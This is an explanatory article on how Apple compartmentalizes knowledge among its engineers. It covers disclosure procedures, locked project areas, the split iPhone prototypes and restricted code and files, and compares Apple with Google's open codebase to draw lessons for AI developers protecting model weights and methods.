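# Apple's compartmentalized engineering teams and what they suggest for AI developers

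## Closed teams at Apple, open codebases elsewhere

For decades, Apple has told its engineers only as much about unreleased products as their own work requires. In *Keeping Company Secrets* (2012), a talk at Stanford University, Adam Lashinsky described employees who first saw the finished version of a product they had worked on when Apple unveiled it to the public. Google did nearly the opposite with its software, letting most of its engineers read most of the company's code. Both companies have thrived, so commercial success alone doesn't show which approach is better.

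Apple's approach is called compartmentalization, which means dividing an organization's knowledge so that each person can reach only the part their work covers. The term comes from government secrecy. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a grouping of information that controls access "more finely than with hierarchical security classification alone". Hierarchical classification sorts people by clearance level, and compartments further restrict access within each level, so two officials with the same clearance can work on neighbouring programmes and know nothing about each other's work.

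Under a need-to-know rule, people get access to walled-off information only if their work requires it, however trusted or senior they are. Under one of the official definitions in NIST's *need-to-know* entry, the holder of the information must decide that the recipient requires that specific item to carry out official duties.

An open codebase is source code that most of a company's engineers can read by default. Unlike open-source software, it isn't available to the public. Google's engineers described theirs in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), with figures up to 2015. More than 25,000 developers, 95 percent of the company's total, worked in one shared repository of about two billion lines, and full-time engineers could see over 99 percent of its files.

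### One bug under two rules

Suppose an engineer works on a calendar app that crashes whenever a user changes time zones. She traces the crash to a date-handling component that another team maintains.

An engineer at Google in 2015 who ran into a bug in another team's component could search the shared repository, open that team's files, find the faulty line and fix it in her own workspace. Automated tests checked the change, and another developer reviewed the quality of the code. An owner of that part of the codebase, usually someone on the team responsible for it, then decided whether to accept the change. Once the owner approved it, every other team could use the corrected component immediately, and Google's systems rebuilt and retested the software that depended on it.

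Under a strict need-to-know rule, the same engineer can read only her own code. She can see what her app sent to the date component and what came back. She reports the symptom to the other team, if she knows which team that is, and waits. An engineer there has to reproduce a crash in an app he may not be allowed to open. If the component changed because of an unannounced device, he may fix it without being free to explain the cause, and she may meanwhile have built a workaround based on a wrong guess. This half of the example illustrates the rule at its strictest, and whether Apple handles its code this way is a separate question.

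Open codebases have drawbacks too. Some Google teams wrote no documentation because they expected colleagues to read their code, and those colleagues then relied on internal details that the teams had never meant to support. From 2011 Google made new interfaces (the points at which one program calls on another) private by default, so a team had to mark an interface as suitable for others to use. Even Google, the standard example of an open codebase, kept a small set of highly confidential code under tighter control, which could include files with business-critical algorithms. It also logged who read which file.

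Google's engineers thought their open-codebase model would work badly in a company that hides large parts of its code between groups. The effect of access rules depends on how a company reviews changes, assigns ownership and expects colleagues to treat one another, so a firm that copied only the rules, whether open or closed, would get only part of the effect.

### Secrecy from outsiders and secrecy from colleagues

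Almost every company hides its unreleased products from competitors and the press. *The Secrets Apple Keeps*, an excerpt from Lashinsky's book *Inside Apple* published in *Fortune* in February 2012, calls this external secrecy and gives Apple's commercial reasons for it. A surprise launch brings press coverage, and a head of security told new employees that this coverage was worth millions of dollars. Customers who know a new product is coming put off buying the current one. Apple said that expectations of a new iPhone had hurt sales of the iPhone 4 in the summer of 2011. An early announcement also gives rivals time to respond.

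Apple's secrecy is unusual because it extends to the company's own employees. Apple hired many people into jobs that it would not explain until they had joined. Bob Borchers, who marketed the early iPhone, recalled an orientation session at which half of the new hires could not tell the others what they were there to do. Employees could discuss a secret project only with people who had been cleared for it, or "disclosed" in Apple's term. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication that interviewed Lashinsky, noted that Apple's own staff had waited anxiously, along with the public, to find out what the new iPad would be. The practice predates the book. In 2000, Jon Rubinstein, at one time Apple's senior hardware executive, told Business Week, "We have cells, like a terrorist organization."

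A company keeps a secret from outsiders by relying on the people who know it to stay silent, out of loyalty or fear of dismissal. Keeping the secret from other employees as well reduces the number of people who could leak it, deliberately or by accident. Internal secrecy therefore supports external secrecy, and a company could in principle adopt it for that reason alone.

According to Lashinsky, Apple had other motives for separating its teams. Some were competing with one another without knowing it, but more often the separation reflected a belief that people should mind their own business. He reported that employees who could not meddle in other groups' work had more time for their own, and that those below a certain level knew too little to play office politics. This is plausible, and some engineers would welcome it. But Lashinsky measured neither the time saved nor the time lost by people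 like the engineer with the crashing calendar, who spends part of the week waiting for an answer.

### A company divided by expertise

Apple's careers pages describe the company as a functional organization, divided by expertise (hardware, software, design) rather than by product, in which the people with the most expertise in an area make the decisions for that area. Internal secrecy would be simpler to run if each product had its own division, with its own designers and engineers behind a locked door.

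Joel Podolny and Morten Hansen gave the fullest published defence of Apple's structure in their 2020 Harvard Business Review article "How Apple Is Organized for Innovation". Thomé e Castro (2022) laid out their argument for readers in agribusiness in the review *Do We Need a Different Culture*. Most large companies reorganize into business units as they grow. Each unit covers a region or a group of products, is responsible for its own profit, and employs all the specialists it needs. Apple kept the structure it had when it was small, which groups people by specialism. Experts lead these groups rather than general managers, on the theory that specialists want a boss who understands their work and will judge it on its merits.

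Such leaders are supposed to know the details. Podolny and Hansen give the example of rounded corners. A rectangle's corners are usually rounded with arcs of a circle, but the curvature then changes abruptly where each arc begins, which shows in the way light reflects off the surface. Apple uses a "squircle", a shape whose curvature changes continuously. Senior leaders question their teams on details this small, down to program code.

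*Apple University Dean on Apple's Organizational Structure* (2020), a blog post, reprints a passage from an article in which Podolny and Hansen observed that the chief executive held the only position where the functional groups of design, engineering, operations, marketing and retail met for any of Apple's main products. Lashinsky had given a similar account eight years earlier, writing that employees and their projects were pieces of a puzzle that only people at the top of the company saw complete.

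Podolny and Hansen both worked for Apple University, the company's internal school, and Podolny was an Apple vice president, so their account is the official one. The same post collected replies from self-identified former employees who disputed it. One recalled that in his day the iPod and iPhone had a separate organization, which had more focus and more freedom from the rest of the company. Another, who had spent more than four years on the Apple Watch and health features, thought that groups were still highly organized around products; he had known about three people on the iPhone team. Both descriptions are probably true, with the formal chart organized by specialism and daily work clustered around devices. The chart still followed specialism in April 2026, when Apple merged its hardware groups. Gurman reported for Bloomberg in *Apple to focus hardware team into five key areas under Johny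 Srouji* that the new divisions were hardware engineering, silicon, advanced technologies, platform architecture and project management, none of which is a product.

Such a company cannot work without constant cooperation between groups. No group at Apple has all the skills to build a secret device alone, as a business unit with its own specialists could in theory. According to Apple's careers pages, a single key component may need dozens of specialist teams. Each team must learn something about the secret product, ideally only its own share, so the compartments run across departments. A few people from each of many groups know about a project, while the colleagues beside them do not. This is harder to run than a locked division, and somebody has to carry information between groups that cannot talk freely. Former insiders told Lashinsky that the cooperation came from Apple's command-and-control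 structure. Podolny and Hansen put more weight on debate between the functions and on the likelihood that managers who do not truly collaborate will lose their posts.

Engineering program managers coordinate teams, keep product schedules and carry some of the information between Apple's closed groups, and Apple is now cutting their number. John Ternus, previously the head of hardware engineering, succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September 2026, under a plan that Apple (2026) had announced in April. By the end of the month, the hardware division had begun to remove roughly six directors and a number of other program managers, according to Mint's *Faster launches, more job cuts*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Observer's *Apple CEO John Ternus Wants a Faster, Bolder $5 Trillion Empire* (2026) reported that the aim was fewer layers between engineers and senior executives. It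 is too early to tell what effect the cuts will have. They might speed decisions, because Apple's functions meet at the top, but they might also leave closed groups with fewer people whose job is to know what other groups are doing.

### What AI developers might hide, and how good the evidence is

Companies that build AI systems face a similar choice to Apple's, and some reportedly already restrict what their own staff know. They have three kinds of information to protect. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models, often short enough for one person to remember. Product plans cover what the company intends to release and when.

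Apple's secrecy developed around product plans, which stop being secret on launch day. An AI developer would have to apply it to model weights and methods that may stay valuable for longer, and to research in which one team may need another team's results. How far Apple's experience can guide such a company depends on how well the restrictions have prevented leaks and theft, how much they have burdened its engineers, and whether they would have similar effects in AI development.

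The evidence on all of this is thinner than Apple's fame would suggest. Apple publishes little about how it works, and its careers pages emphasize collaboration without mentioning need-to-know. In *Secrets at Apple's Core*, Lashinsky (2012) told his Stanford audience that the world knew Apple's products, advertising and brand, and mistook this for knowing the company. TechRadar's *Apple's rampant culture of secrecy detailed* reported that his book rests on interviews with scores of former employees. Many of the people he quotes are anonymous, and former employees who talk to a journalist are a self-selected group. Some have a grievance and others are nostalgic. The people best placed to correct them still work at Apple and can be fired for talking.

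Some of the stories may not be true. According to company lore, plainclothes Apple security agents listened at the bar of a restaurant beside the campus, and employees had lost their jobs over loose talk there. Lashinsky wrote that it didn't matter whether this was true, because employees repeated it and so watched what they said. That is reasonable in a portrait of a culture, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether Apple's controls work.

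His account also dates from early 2012, within months of Steve Jobs's death, and describes habits that formed under Jobs. Cook then ran the company for 15 years, so any single practice may have become stricter or lapsed since. Court filings give later and more exact detail, but claims in a plaintiff's or prosecutor's complaint are allegations until proven. The Google figures are only a little more recent. They stop in 2015 and come from engineers who were explaining why their employer had made a good choice.

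## How Apple decides who may know about a project

The best-documented part of Apple's system is the procedure for letting someone in on a secret project. Lashinsky pieced it together from former employees' accounts in 2012. An FBI agent has since described it in a sworn statement, and Apple's lawyers have done so in the company's own lawsuit. These sources had different reasons for describing it, and their accounts largely agree.

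### Joining before knowing the job

Apple has hired people into unexplained jobs, which Lashinsky's *This is how Apple keeps the secrets* (2012), the online version of his *Fortune* excerpt, calls "dummy positions". One engineer who joined from graduate school knew only that the work had something to do with the iPod. Apple recruited for the first iPhone in much the same way. Scott Forstall, who ran the iPhone's software, testified in August 2012 in Apple's court case against Samsung that he had told candidates the project was too secret to name and would take up their nights and weekends for a couple of years (Fortune, *19 incredible Apple secrets revealed in court*, 2012). He also couldn't tell them who their boss would be (AppleInsider, *Scott Forstall describes iOS development challenges in Samsung trial*).

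All new employees, whatever they were about to work on, spent half of their first day, usually a Monday, in orientation. The part they remembered was the security briefing, in which the head of security explained how valuable surprise was to Apple and warned that the company would quickly fire anyone who revealed a secret, even by accident. Steve Jobs repeated the warning at all-company broadcasts and added a threat of prosecution. Apple also gave each newcomer an "iBuddy", a colleague outside their own team who could answer questions, though presumably not many about the project itself.

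### Becoming disclosed

The rest of the procedure applies to one project at a time. *Criminal Complaint* (Proudfoot, 2018) sets out the steps for Apple's self-driving car project. Eric Proudfoot, the FBI agent investigating Apple engineer Xiaolang Zhang, relied on interviews with Apple and documents it supplied. Zhang later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets (Collision Repair, *AV espionage*).

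Someone already disclosed on the project must sponsor the newcomer by filing a request, with a business justification, through an internal software tool. An administrator approves or denies the request, and Apple keeps a record of every disclosure. Disclosed employees must also attend an in-person secrecy training for that project. They may then discuss the project with other disclosed people, and Apple may give them particular documents. They may not bring in anyone else on their own authority.

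This could happen quickly. Zhang started at Apple on 7 December 2015 and attended the secrecy training two days later. Weibao Wang, a software engineer on the same project, started on 7 March 2016 and had his training on 23 March, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023). These dates are hard to reconcile with Lashinsky's report that Apple withheld information from new members of a group until they had earned their manager's trust. Apple had hired both men for the car project, so they had a clear business reason to know about it from the start. Apple may have applied the probation mainly to other kinds of newcomer, or may have dropped it.

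An outsider can't really apply for access, because she isn't supposed to know there is anything to apply for and only a disclosed person can act as sponsor. If her expertise would help, somebody inside has to realize it and make the case for her. Under the official definition of need-to-know quoted earlier, whoever holds the information decides who gets it. At Apple the holder only proposes, and an administrator decides. This stops a friendly team from quietly sharing the project more widely, but the administrator may understand the engineering less well than the sponsor and have to take much of the justification on trust.

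### Walls, badges and meetings

Employees who have not been told about a project mostly notice the building work. In Lashinsky's account, carpenters put up new walls and doors, and frosted glass replaces clear windows. Some rooms, known as lockdown rooms, have no windows. Badges that used to open the area stop working. A former senior executive recalled special locks and extra doors on one floor to hide a single team, whose members signed additional agreements not to discuss the project with anyone, including their spouses and children. Forstall's iPhone team had worked on a similarly locked floor with badge readers and cameras, called the "purple dorm" after the project's code name, Purple.

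New walls hide the work, but they also show other employees that Apple is keeping something secret. Apple handled the car project more discreetly. Business Insider quoted the January 2019 criminal complaint against a second engineer, Jizhong Chen, in which an FBI agent wrote that Apple did not list the project in the building that housed it. Only disclosed employees knew it was there. Apple's industrial design lab, by contrast, was permanently closed to nearly everyone, whatever project was under way inside.

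A code name lets people book rooms and label files without describing the product, but Apple treats the name as confidential too. Its yearly Business Conduct course, which Zhang took, listed project code names as confidential, along with timelines and staffing.

That causes trouble when people meet, because everyone in the room must be disclosed on a secret before anyone mentions it. In his Stanford talk, Lashinsky described the "awkward kabuki dance" in which people try to find out whether a colleague is disclosed without naming the topic. Suppose an antenna engineer suspects that a battery engineer is working on the same unreleased watch. If she asks him about it by its code name and he isn't disclosed, she has told him that the project exists. She might ask which building he has been working in, but someone on a different secret project could give the same answer. Apple's record of disclosures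 would show whether he is disclosed, but Proudfoot didn't say whether ordinary employees can look at it.

Lashinsky compared these teams to the cells of a resistance movement behind enemy lines, whose members know too little to incriminate a comrade. The main benefit is that an employee who talks carelessly or takes a bribe can give away only what his own group knows. But unlike resistance cells, which can avoid one another, Apple's groups have to make parts that fit into one device. Apple also did little to hide its employees from each other. It had no organization charts, but an internal directory listed each employee's name, group, manager and location. An engineer could look up almost any colleague without knowing what that colleague was making.

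### Apple's own description in 2026

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and two former Apple employees. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) describes at length how the company protects its secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, so a company suing over one has a strong incentive to present its rules as strict and general. The description is good evidence of what the rules are but weaker evidence of how well people follow them.

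According to Apple, only people with "a demonstrated business need" may know about a project. The company limits access to project files in a similar way and uses code names to prevent leaks. A badge may open only certain buildings, or parts of them, depending on the holder's team and role, and anyone without a badge needs an escort. All employees sign an Intellectual Property Agreement as a condition of employment and take the Business Conduct course each year.

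Much of this matches what former employees told Lashinsky 14 years earlier. Apple still uses the word "disclosed" the same way, still asks for a work-related reason, and still limits badge access by area. The central rule has stayed in place since Jobs ran the company, through all of Cook's time as chief executive.

The 2026 account does not mention some of the 2012 details, including the frosted glass, the dummy positions and the meeting rule. This is weak evidence that Apple has dropped them, because its lawyers needed to show reasonable precautions, and describing unexplained job offers would not have helped. It is more doubtful that Apple still uses extra agreements for especially secret projects. Proudfoot recorded the agreement that Zhang signed and the training he attended, but mentioned no separate contract for the car. The project training may have replaced such agreements, since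 it also covered the rule that family members should not have access to information about the project.

Lashinsky thought the court papers supported his reporting. In *Cracking the Code of Apple's Notorious Secrecy Efforts* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019), he wrote that the complaint against Chen detailed techniques he had previously only heard about. The agreement is some evidence that the reporting is accurate. His informants had left Apple and some may have wanted to embarrass it, while the FBI got its information largely from the company, so an error shared by both accounts would have to serve both sides' interests.

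### How many people knew about the car

FBI agents gave headcounts for the car project in two complaints about six months apart.

| | Complaint against Zhang, July 2018 | Complaint against Chen, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple employees | over 135,000 | about 140,000 |
| Disclosed on the project | about 5,000 (3.7%) | about 5,000 (3.6%) |
| Smaller group with more access | about 2,700 with access to project databases (2.0%) | about 1,200 core employees (0.9%) |

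In January 2019, roughly one Apple employee in 28 could officially know about the car, and one in 117 was a core employee. These ratios make the circle look smaller than it was, because Apple's headcount includes shop staff, who had no part in designing the car. The share among engineers must have been higher. Five thousand is also a lot of people to trust with a secret, and many more than the iPhone team of 2004, which could fit behind one set of locked doors.

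Proudfoot wrote that 2,700 people had access to at least one of the project's confidential databases. Core employees, such as Zhang, who worked on the car full time, got that access without a separate request, and other disclosed employees could apply for it. The 2,700 therefore included the core group and everyone whose application had succeeded, although The Week (2018) described them all as "core" employees. The difference between the 2,700 and the 1,200 doesn't show that Apple cut the core group by more than half in six months.

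If there were already about 1,200 core employees in 2018, some 1,500 other people had obtained access to the databases. That is only an estimate, since Proudfoot gave no core count. The two complaints also used "core" for slightly different privileges. Business Insider reported that Chen's 1,200 had access to the project's building, while Pressman and Lashinsky took "core" to mean full access to project information. The comparison can't show whether Apple tightened or loosened its controls between the two dates, but it does show that core access required more than being disclosed, and that most disclosed people didn't have it.

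### Shared parts, managers and good guesses

In January 2019, about 3,800 of the 5,000 disclosed employees were not core employees. Many were probably specialists who worked mainly on other products, and some may have been lawyers or buyers.

Apple has to judge how much to tell people who contribute to a secret project. Suppose one team makes a wireless chip for all of Apple's devices, and an unannounced headset needs the chip to use less power. Apple could give the team a new power limit without explaining it, so that fewer people know about the headset. But if the limit turns out to be impossible, the team can't suggest a bigger battery or a cooler position for the chip, because it doesn't know there is a headset. Apple could tell the whole team about the headset, but then dozens more people would know the secret because of a single power limit. Or it could tell only the team's leader,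 who would have to pass on instructions she isn't allowed to explain.

Apple's rule would permit any of these, depending on whether "need" means that the work is impossible without the information or that it would go better with it. Lashinsky's Stanford talk suggests that Apple often read the word narrowly. He had spoken to fairly senior iPhone hardware engineers who didn't know what the phone's user interface would look like until the day it was announced.

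Seniority at Apple doesn't reliably determine who knows about a project. Lashinsky wrote that it wasn't uncommon for employees to have badges that opened doors their boss's badge could not. David Shayer, a former Apple software engineer, gave an extreme example in an account that Gruber (2020) quoted at length. In late 2005, the director of iPod software, who was Shayer's boss's boss, privately assigned him to help two engineers from the US Department of Energy build a special iPod. Shayer's own boss didn't know about the project, and Shayer was to report only to the director.

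This was not an ordinary Apple product, and the assignment may never have gone through the usual procedure. But the director solved a problem that any such arrangement creates. A manager who can't enter the room can't judge the work done there or tell whether it excuses a missed deadline elsewhere, so somebody who is disclosed has to take over that part of the manager's job.

Senior people tend to know more because their work involves more projects, but below the very top, seniority alone is not supposed to give anyone access. In 2021 Apple sued Simon Lancaster, a former materials specialist, over an alleged breach of this principle. AppleInsider's *Apple sues former employee over device leaks to media* reported Apple's claim that he had used his seniority to get into meetings and documents outside his job. Apple said that it told him not to attend one meeting about a secret project, that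 he went anyway, and that it warned him again during the meeting. Apple alleged that he had learned more secrets by the time he left. Lancaster denied having improperly used his seniority, according to AppleInsider's *Former Apple employee denies he leaked trade secrets to media*. If Apple's version is right, the meeting rule depended on somebody in the room being willing to challenge a senior colleague, and the challenge came too late to keep him from learning more.

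An engineer may also work out the secret on her own, from the frosted glass that went up, the specialists who moved behind it, and a specification that makes sense only for a certain kind of device. She may then understand the product better than a disclosed colleague who has seen only one part of it. She still isn't disclosed, because disclosure is a permission that Apple grants and records when someone has a business reason to know, and guessing correctly doesn't give her one.

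The secrecy training for Apple's car project covered confirming a colleague's guesses. Business Insider quoted a passage of the Chen complaint in which the FBI agent listed the consequences of giving information "or confirmation of information" to people not cleared to know about the project. The rule is demanding, because an employee who laughs at a colleague's wrong guesses and goes quiet at the right one has confirmed it. He has to refuse to answer every guess in the same way, even the absurd ones.

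### Confidentiality agreements and security clearances

An employee who guesses what a secret project is remains bound by her confidentiality agreement, which is separate from disclosure. The Intellectual Property Agreement forbids employees to use or reveal Apple's proprietary information except as their job requires. Gjovik (2024) filed in court a labor board complaint that quoted Apple's intranet, which since at least April 2021 had defined confidential information as anything "not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple". A correct guess about an unannounced product would seem to qualify, so she could get into trouble for repeating it even though nobody had told her.

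Employees who sign Apple's confidentiality agreement promise to keep its secrets, but they must also be disclosed on a project before they may learn about it. Zhang signed his agreement on 28 October 2015, almost six weeks before he started work, and its terms continued after he left. His access ended on 30 April 2018, when he told his supervisor that he was resigning and Apple's security staff shut off his badge and network account. Apple asks employees throughout the company to make the same promise, but it disclosed fewer than one in 25 of them on the car project.

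A government security clearance covers many subjects, up to a level of sensitivity that officials set after looking into a person's background. Disclosure at Apple covers one project, so someone disclosed on the car had no claim to hear about the next iPhone. Disclosure is closer to admission to a compartment in government. A former employee of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, told Lashinsky that Apple sounded a lot like his old workplace, where he had kept a mirror on his computer to check that nobody was standing behind him.

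But the agency asks both whether its staff can be trusted and whether they need to know. Apple's formal procedure for the car project covered only the need to know, and left trust to hiring, training and managers' impressions. Zhang easily met that test because he worked on the car full time and had a clear business reason to use the databases from which he later copied files.

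## How Apple separates prototypes and source code

Apple employees who are disclosed on a project know that it exists, but they may not see the whole product. While Apple developed the first iPhone, from late 2004 until its announcement in January 2007, many people who knew they were building a phone saw only part of it. Hardware engineers tested the device with substitute software, and software engineers wrote programs for a phone whose final shape they had never seen. Former employees have described this split in some detail but have said much less about how Apple controls its source code, the text programmers write that software tools turn into a working program.

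### The two halves of the first iPhone

Steve Jobs approved the iPhone project around the end of 2004, according to Brian Merchant, who interviewed many of the phone's engineers and designers for his book *The One Device* (2017). Greg Christie's human interface team, which designed what users would see and touch, worked in a windowless room. MacRumors reported in *Original iPhone Engineer Greg Christie Gives Details on Development Process* (2014) that Jobs made staff encrypt images of the device and that even cleaners could not enter the room. Christie told Merchant that cleaners were banned because the designers sketched on sliding whiteboards and left the good ideas up. After the team gave Jobs a successful demonstration in February 2005, Apple locked down the team's floor, which became the "purple dorm".

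Tony Fadell's iPod division was meanwhile designing its own phone and didn't know what Christie's group had done. The division built a couple of hundred prototypes, each an iPod with a radio inside, and users dialled with the click wheel, the iPod's circular control. The wheel was hopeless for texting, and Jobs chose the touchscreen instead, but the radio system from the failed design went into the released iPhone. The radio engineers could make progress despite the wrong interface because a radio depends very little on what the screen looks like.

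Apple then gave the iPhone's software to Scott Forstall's group and its hardware to Fadell's. Ken Kocienda, a programmer who joined Forstall's group in 2005, described the software side in the podcast interview *Inside Apple Software Design* (2019). He had to sign an extra confidentiality agreement before his manager would tell him that Apple was making a phone. The group had six or eight software engineers at the time and probably never had more than 20.

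Kocienda wrote the phone's keyboard software on a prototype called the Wallaby, which he described to Quartz in 2018. It was a touchscreen wired to a bare computer board on his desk, and the board was connected to an old Mac that did the computing. He used it for about a year and a half. It responded to his fingers as the real phone would, but he could learn little from it about the finished product's body. According to AppleMagazine's *New design book on the Golden Years at Apple released*, a review of Kocienda's memoir *Creative Selection*, he first saw the real hardware design when Jobs showed it to the public. He hadn't known the product's name either, and had to add "iPhone" to the keyboard's autocorrection dictionary the next day.

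### A stand-in for the real screen

The hardware engineers needed software that could make calls and send texts so that they could test the phone, but Apple did not want most of them to see the real interface. Andy Grignon, a senior iPhone engineer, recalled that the project ended up with two interfaces. People whom Jobs had approved got the real one. Everyone else, including most of the industrial designers who shaped the phone's body, got "Skankphone", an ugly set of red buttons and boxes. The later car project had a similar division, with only some of the disclosed staff being core employees.

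Grignon gave this account to the magazine Fast Co Design. The Next Web's *A look at the Apple ‘Skankphone’, built before the original iPhone release* (2014) repeated it alongside screenshots from an eBay auction of an apparent pre-launch prototype. The screenshots showed many working functions but no hint of the final design. They are useful evidence because most of this history rests on the memories of a few insiders.

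A stand-in interface works as long as it uses the same underlying parts. A call goes through the same radio whether the user presses a crude red box or a polished green button. But some faults appear only under the real interface. Suppose the touchscreen misses some taps while a list is scrolling, and Skankphone has no scrolling lists. The engineer who understands the touch sensor can't reproduce the fault, and the colleague who can see it may not know how the sensor works.

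Grignon dealt with problems of this kind by seating two engineers side by side with a curtain between them. One had the real interface, the other had Skankphone, and they debugged the code together. Nitin Ganatra, who had managed Apple's email team, went into the room with the full interface, then drew its rough proportions on a whiteboard for engineers who couldn't go in. *Apple’s “Skankphone” Was the iPhone’s Ugly Twin Brother* quotes both stories from Fast Co Design. Apple eventually let more engineers see the real interface, though engineers have complained that the company's secrecy delays this kind of joint testing.

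The separation between the hardware and software teams was incomplete, although The Next Web described them as completely isolated from each other. Fadell, who ran the hardware, saw at least some of the software. 9to5Mac's *Exclusive excerpt from upcoming book by ex-Apple engineer*, which introduces a passage from *Creative Selection*, described how Fadell and Phil Schiller, the head of marketing, rejected Kocienda's keyboard design and sent him back to work on it. Christie's designers also worked on both the click-wheel and touchscreen phones.

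Fadell has disputed that there were rival teams. In MacRumors' *Tony Fadell Shares New Details on Prototype iPhone Software* (2017), he said that hardware and software staff had worked together on "a competing set of ideas, not teams". That may well have been true from his position, but an engineer shut out by Grignon's curtain would have seen it differently. Merchant's sources include executives who fell out badly during the project, and one of them, Schiller, has denied a story in Merchant's book (Farber, 2017, *Apple Exec Denies iPhone Story in Book*). But Kocienda and Grignon described the separation from opposite sides, and their accounts fit together.

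Inside the locked area, the software team talked openly. Everyone there was cleared to know about the project, so engineers visited one another's offices to show new demos and discuss what wasn't working. When the keyboard fell behind in the autumn of 2005, their manager, Henri Lamiraux, called every engineer into the hallway and told them to stop all other work and design keyboards. He could do that because the team was small and everyone on it knew about the project. In the café, the engineers avoided the project's code name, Purple, and called it "the thing".

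Kocienda had a harder time when he needed help from outside the group. Apple had a team whose software converted keystrokes into Japanese text, a problem that looked similar to correcting mistyped words. He got permission to ask its engineers how their software worked, as long as he didn't tell them why. They gave him some useful concepts but nothing he could put into his program. He attributed this mainly to the two problems being more different than he had expected, so secrecy alone doesn't explain it.

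As prototypes became portable, they became easier to lose. Near the exit of an engineering hallway, somebody pinned a sheet of paper that read "Wallet? Keys? Prototype?" Former employees described stricter precautions to the New York Times, and TechRadar's *Inside Apple*, a feature from about 2012, repeated their accounts. In the most sensitive test rooms, some workers had to keep devices under black cloaks while working on them. When they took a cloak off, they turned on a red light to warn everyone nearby.

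### What an engineer can read, change or understand

A cloak can't protect source code, because anyone who can read the code can usually copy it. But a company can still limit what its engineers do with code in several ways. An engineer may be unable to read it at all. She may be able to read it but need its owner's approval to change it, which was the normal rule at Google in 2015. Or she may be able to read every line but unable to tell what the code is for.

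An engineer with full access to code can still make mistakes if she doesn't know its purpose. Suppose the engineer with the crashing calendar app can read and edit the date-handling component, and finds a special rule for a screen size that no Apple product on sale has. The rule looks like a leftover, so she might delete it and break date handling on an unannounced watch she has never heard of.

Apple reused as much Mac software as it could in the first iPhone, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the lower layers that handled networking and graphics. Engineers could have maintained that code for the Mac without knowing that another group was adapting it for a phone.

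An even clearer case is WebKit, the software that Apple's Safari browser uses to display web pages. Apple publishes WebKit's source code. Kocienda's first job on the iPhone was to make Safari small enough for it, and that work was secret. Any change to the code that made sense only on a small touchscreen would have been a clue to the iPhone, so Apple presumably kept such changes out of the public copy until the launch.

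### What is known about access to Apple's code

Nobody at Apple appears to have published anything like the Google engineers' account of their shared repository. It isn't publicly clear whether Apple divides its source code by project, who gives engineers access to it, or whether engineers who are disclosed on a project automatically get access to its code. Apple's source code usually makes news because something has gone wrong, as when the iPhone's boot code leaked in 2018.

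The most useful first-hand account is David Shayer's 2020 article in TidBITS, an online publication about Apple, on the secret iPod he helped build for the US Department of Energy. iDrop News' *Apple Once Built an iPod That Was So Secret* identified the two visitors he worked with as engineers from Bechtel, a contractor. They had no access to the server that held the source code, according to tech-en.netlify.app's *Top Secret iPod case*, a translated copy of the article. Shayer gave them the current code on a DVD and told them it could not leave the building.

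When the visitors had finished, they could keep their modified version of the iPod's operating system, but not the modified source code. A finished program runs without its source code, and working out how it was written from the program alone is slow and difficult. Apple could therefore let them leave with a working device without making it easy for them to build another.

Accounts differ on whether the visitors received the source code on a DVD. HotHardware's *Read How Apple Engineers Covertly Helped The U.S. Government* reported that they never received the code, but this is probably mistaken, because a passage from Shayer's own article, quoted in *The Case of the Top Secret iPod* (2020), mentions the disc. HotHardware also reported that Fadell had called Shayer's story "absolutely spot on".

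Shayer's own access is a better guide to the rules for staff than his visitors' access, since any company would restrict outsiders. He could copy the current iPod code onto a disc and hand it over, though he did so on a director's orders. Over the years he had worked on almost every part of the iPod's software except the programs that decode music files, which he avoided because the mathematics was too advanced. In 2005, an ordinary engineer in the iPod group could apparently read most of the product's code. That doesn't show that he could have opened the code for the Mac or for the touchscreen phone, whose interface designers were working behind badge readers at the time.

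Engineers at Apple could learn about a secret project from bug reports, even without access to its code. They record software faults in a shared system called Radar, which Richard Williamson, one of the managers of the iPhone's software, told Merchant was open to many people. A curious engineer could browse the reports to find out what colleagues were working on, so members of a secret project had to think about how to "cover your tracks there". A report that a phone app drops calls, for example, would have revealed the iPhone. Apple may divide its source code strictly, but in the mid-2000s it had at least one shared tool in which secret teams had to be careful about what they wrote.

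### Combining the work of many teams

Apple's teams have to combine their work into one operating system, however the company divides its code. Mark Gurman described the process in a November 2019 Bloomberg report, which TechCentral republished. Apple assembles test versions of its future software, called daily builds, for employees to try. Until 2019, some teams added features that weren't fully tested every day, while others contributed changes once a week. One person familiar with the process compared it to a recipe with too many cooks adding ingredients.

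Test builds of iOS 13, the iPhone software Apple released in September 2019, were sometimes so unstable that testers went days without a usable one. Testers couldn't tell which change had caused a problem because the changes arrived together. Apple had to issue eight updates in the first two months after the release.

For the next version, Apple told its developers to turn off unfinished or faulty features by default. A tester could turn on a single feature through a new internal menu called Flags and see how it affected the rest of the system. If the phone began to crash, the tester could turn the feature off again, and the other teams could carry on with a stable build. The change applied to all of Apple's operating systems, including those for the Mac and the Apple Watch.

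A switch like this hides an unfinished feature from someone who is just using the phone, but it is weak protection for a secret. The feature's code is normally still in the build, where a determined engineer could look for it, and its name in a menu could also be a clue. Gurman's sources described the switches as a way to make test software more stable, and he didn't report that Apple used them to hide features from people who weren't cleared to know about them.

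If a feature really had to stay secret, Apple could leave its code out of the builds it gives to most staff. That would hide the feature much better, but it would not run alongside everyone else's changes until late in development, so conflicts would also appear late. Skankphone was a compromise of sorts that replaced the secret part with a substitute so that engineers could test the rest.

The daily builds also don't show who can read the source code. An employee can install a test version on her phone, find a fault and report it without access to any of the code. Gurman's account is consistent with Apple keeping each team's code private while thousands of people run the same build, but also with Apple letting most of its software engineers read nearly everything and restricting only a few projects.

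### Project files and Access Manager

Apple has been more explicit about its engineering files. In its 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, Apple described a network file repository, hosted by an outside company, that holds confidential engineering files, project documentation and technical data. Employees get access through a system called Access Manager, under terms that allow them to use the repository only for work. Apple said it limits each project's repositories to employees who are currently working on the project and are authorized to view them. An engineer who moves to another project should therefore lose access to the old one's files.

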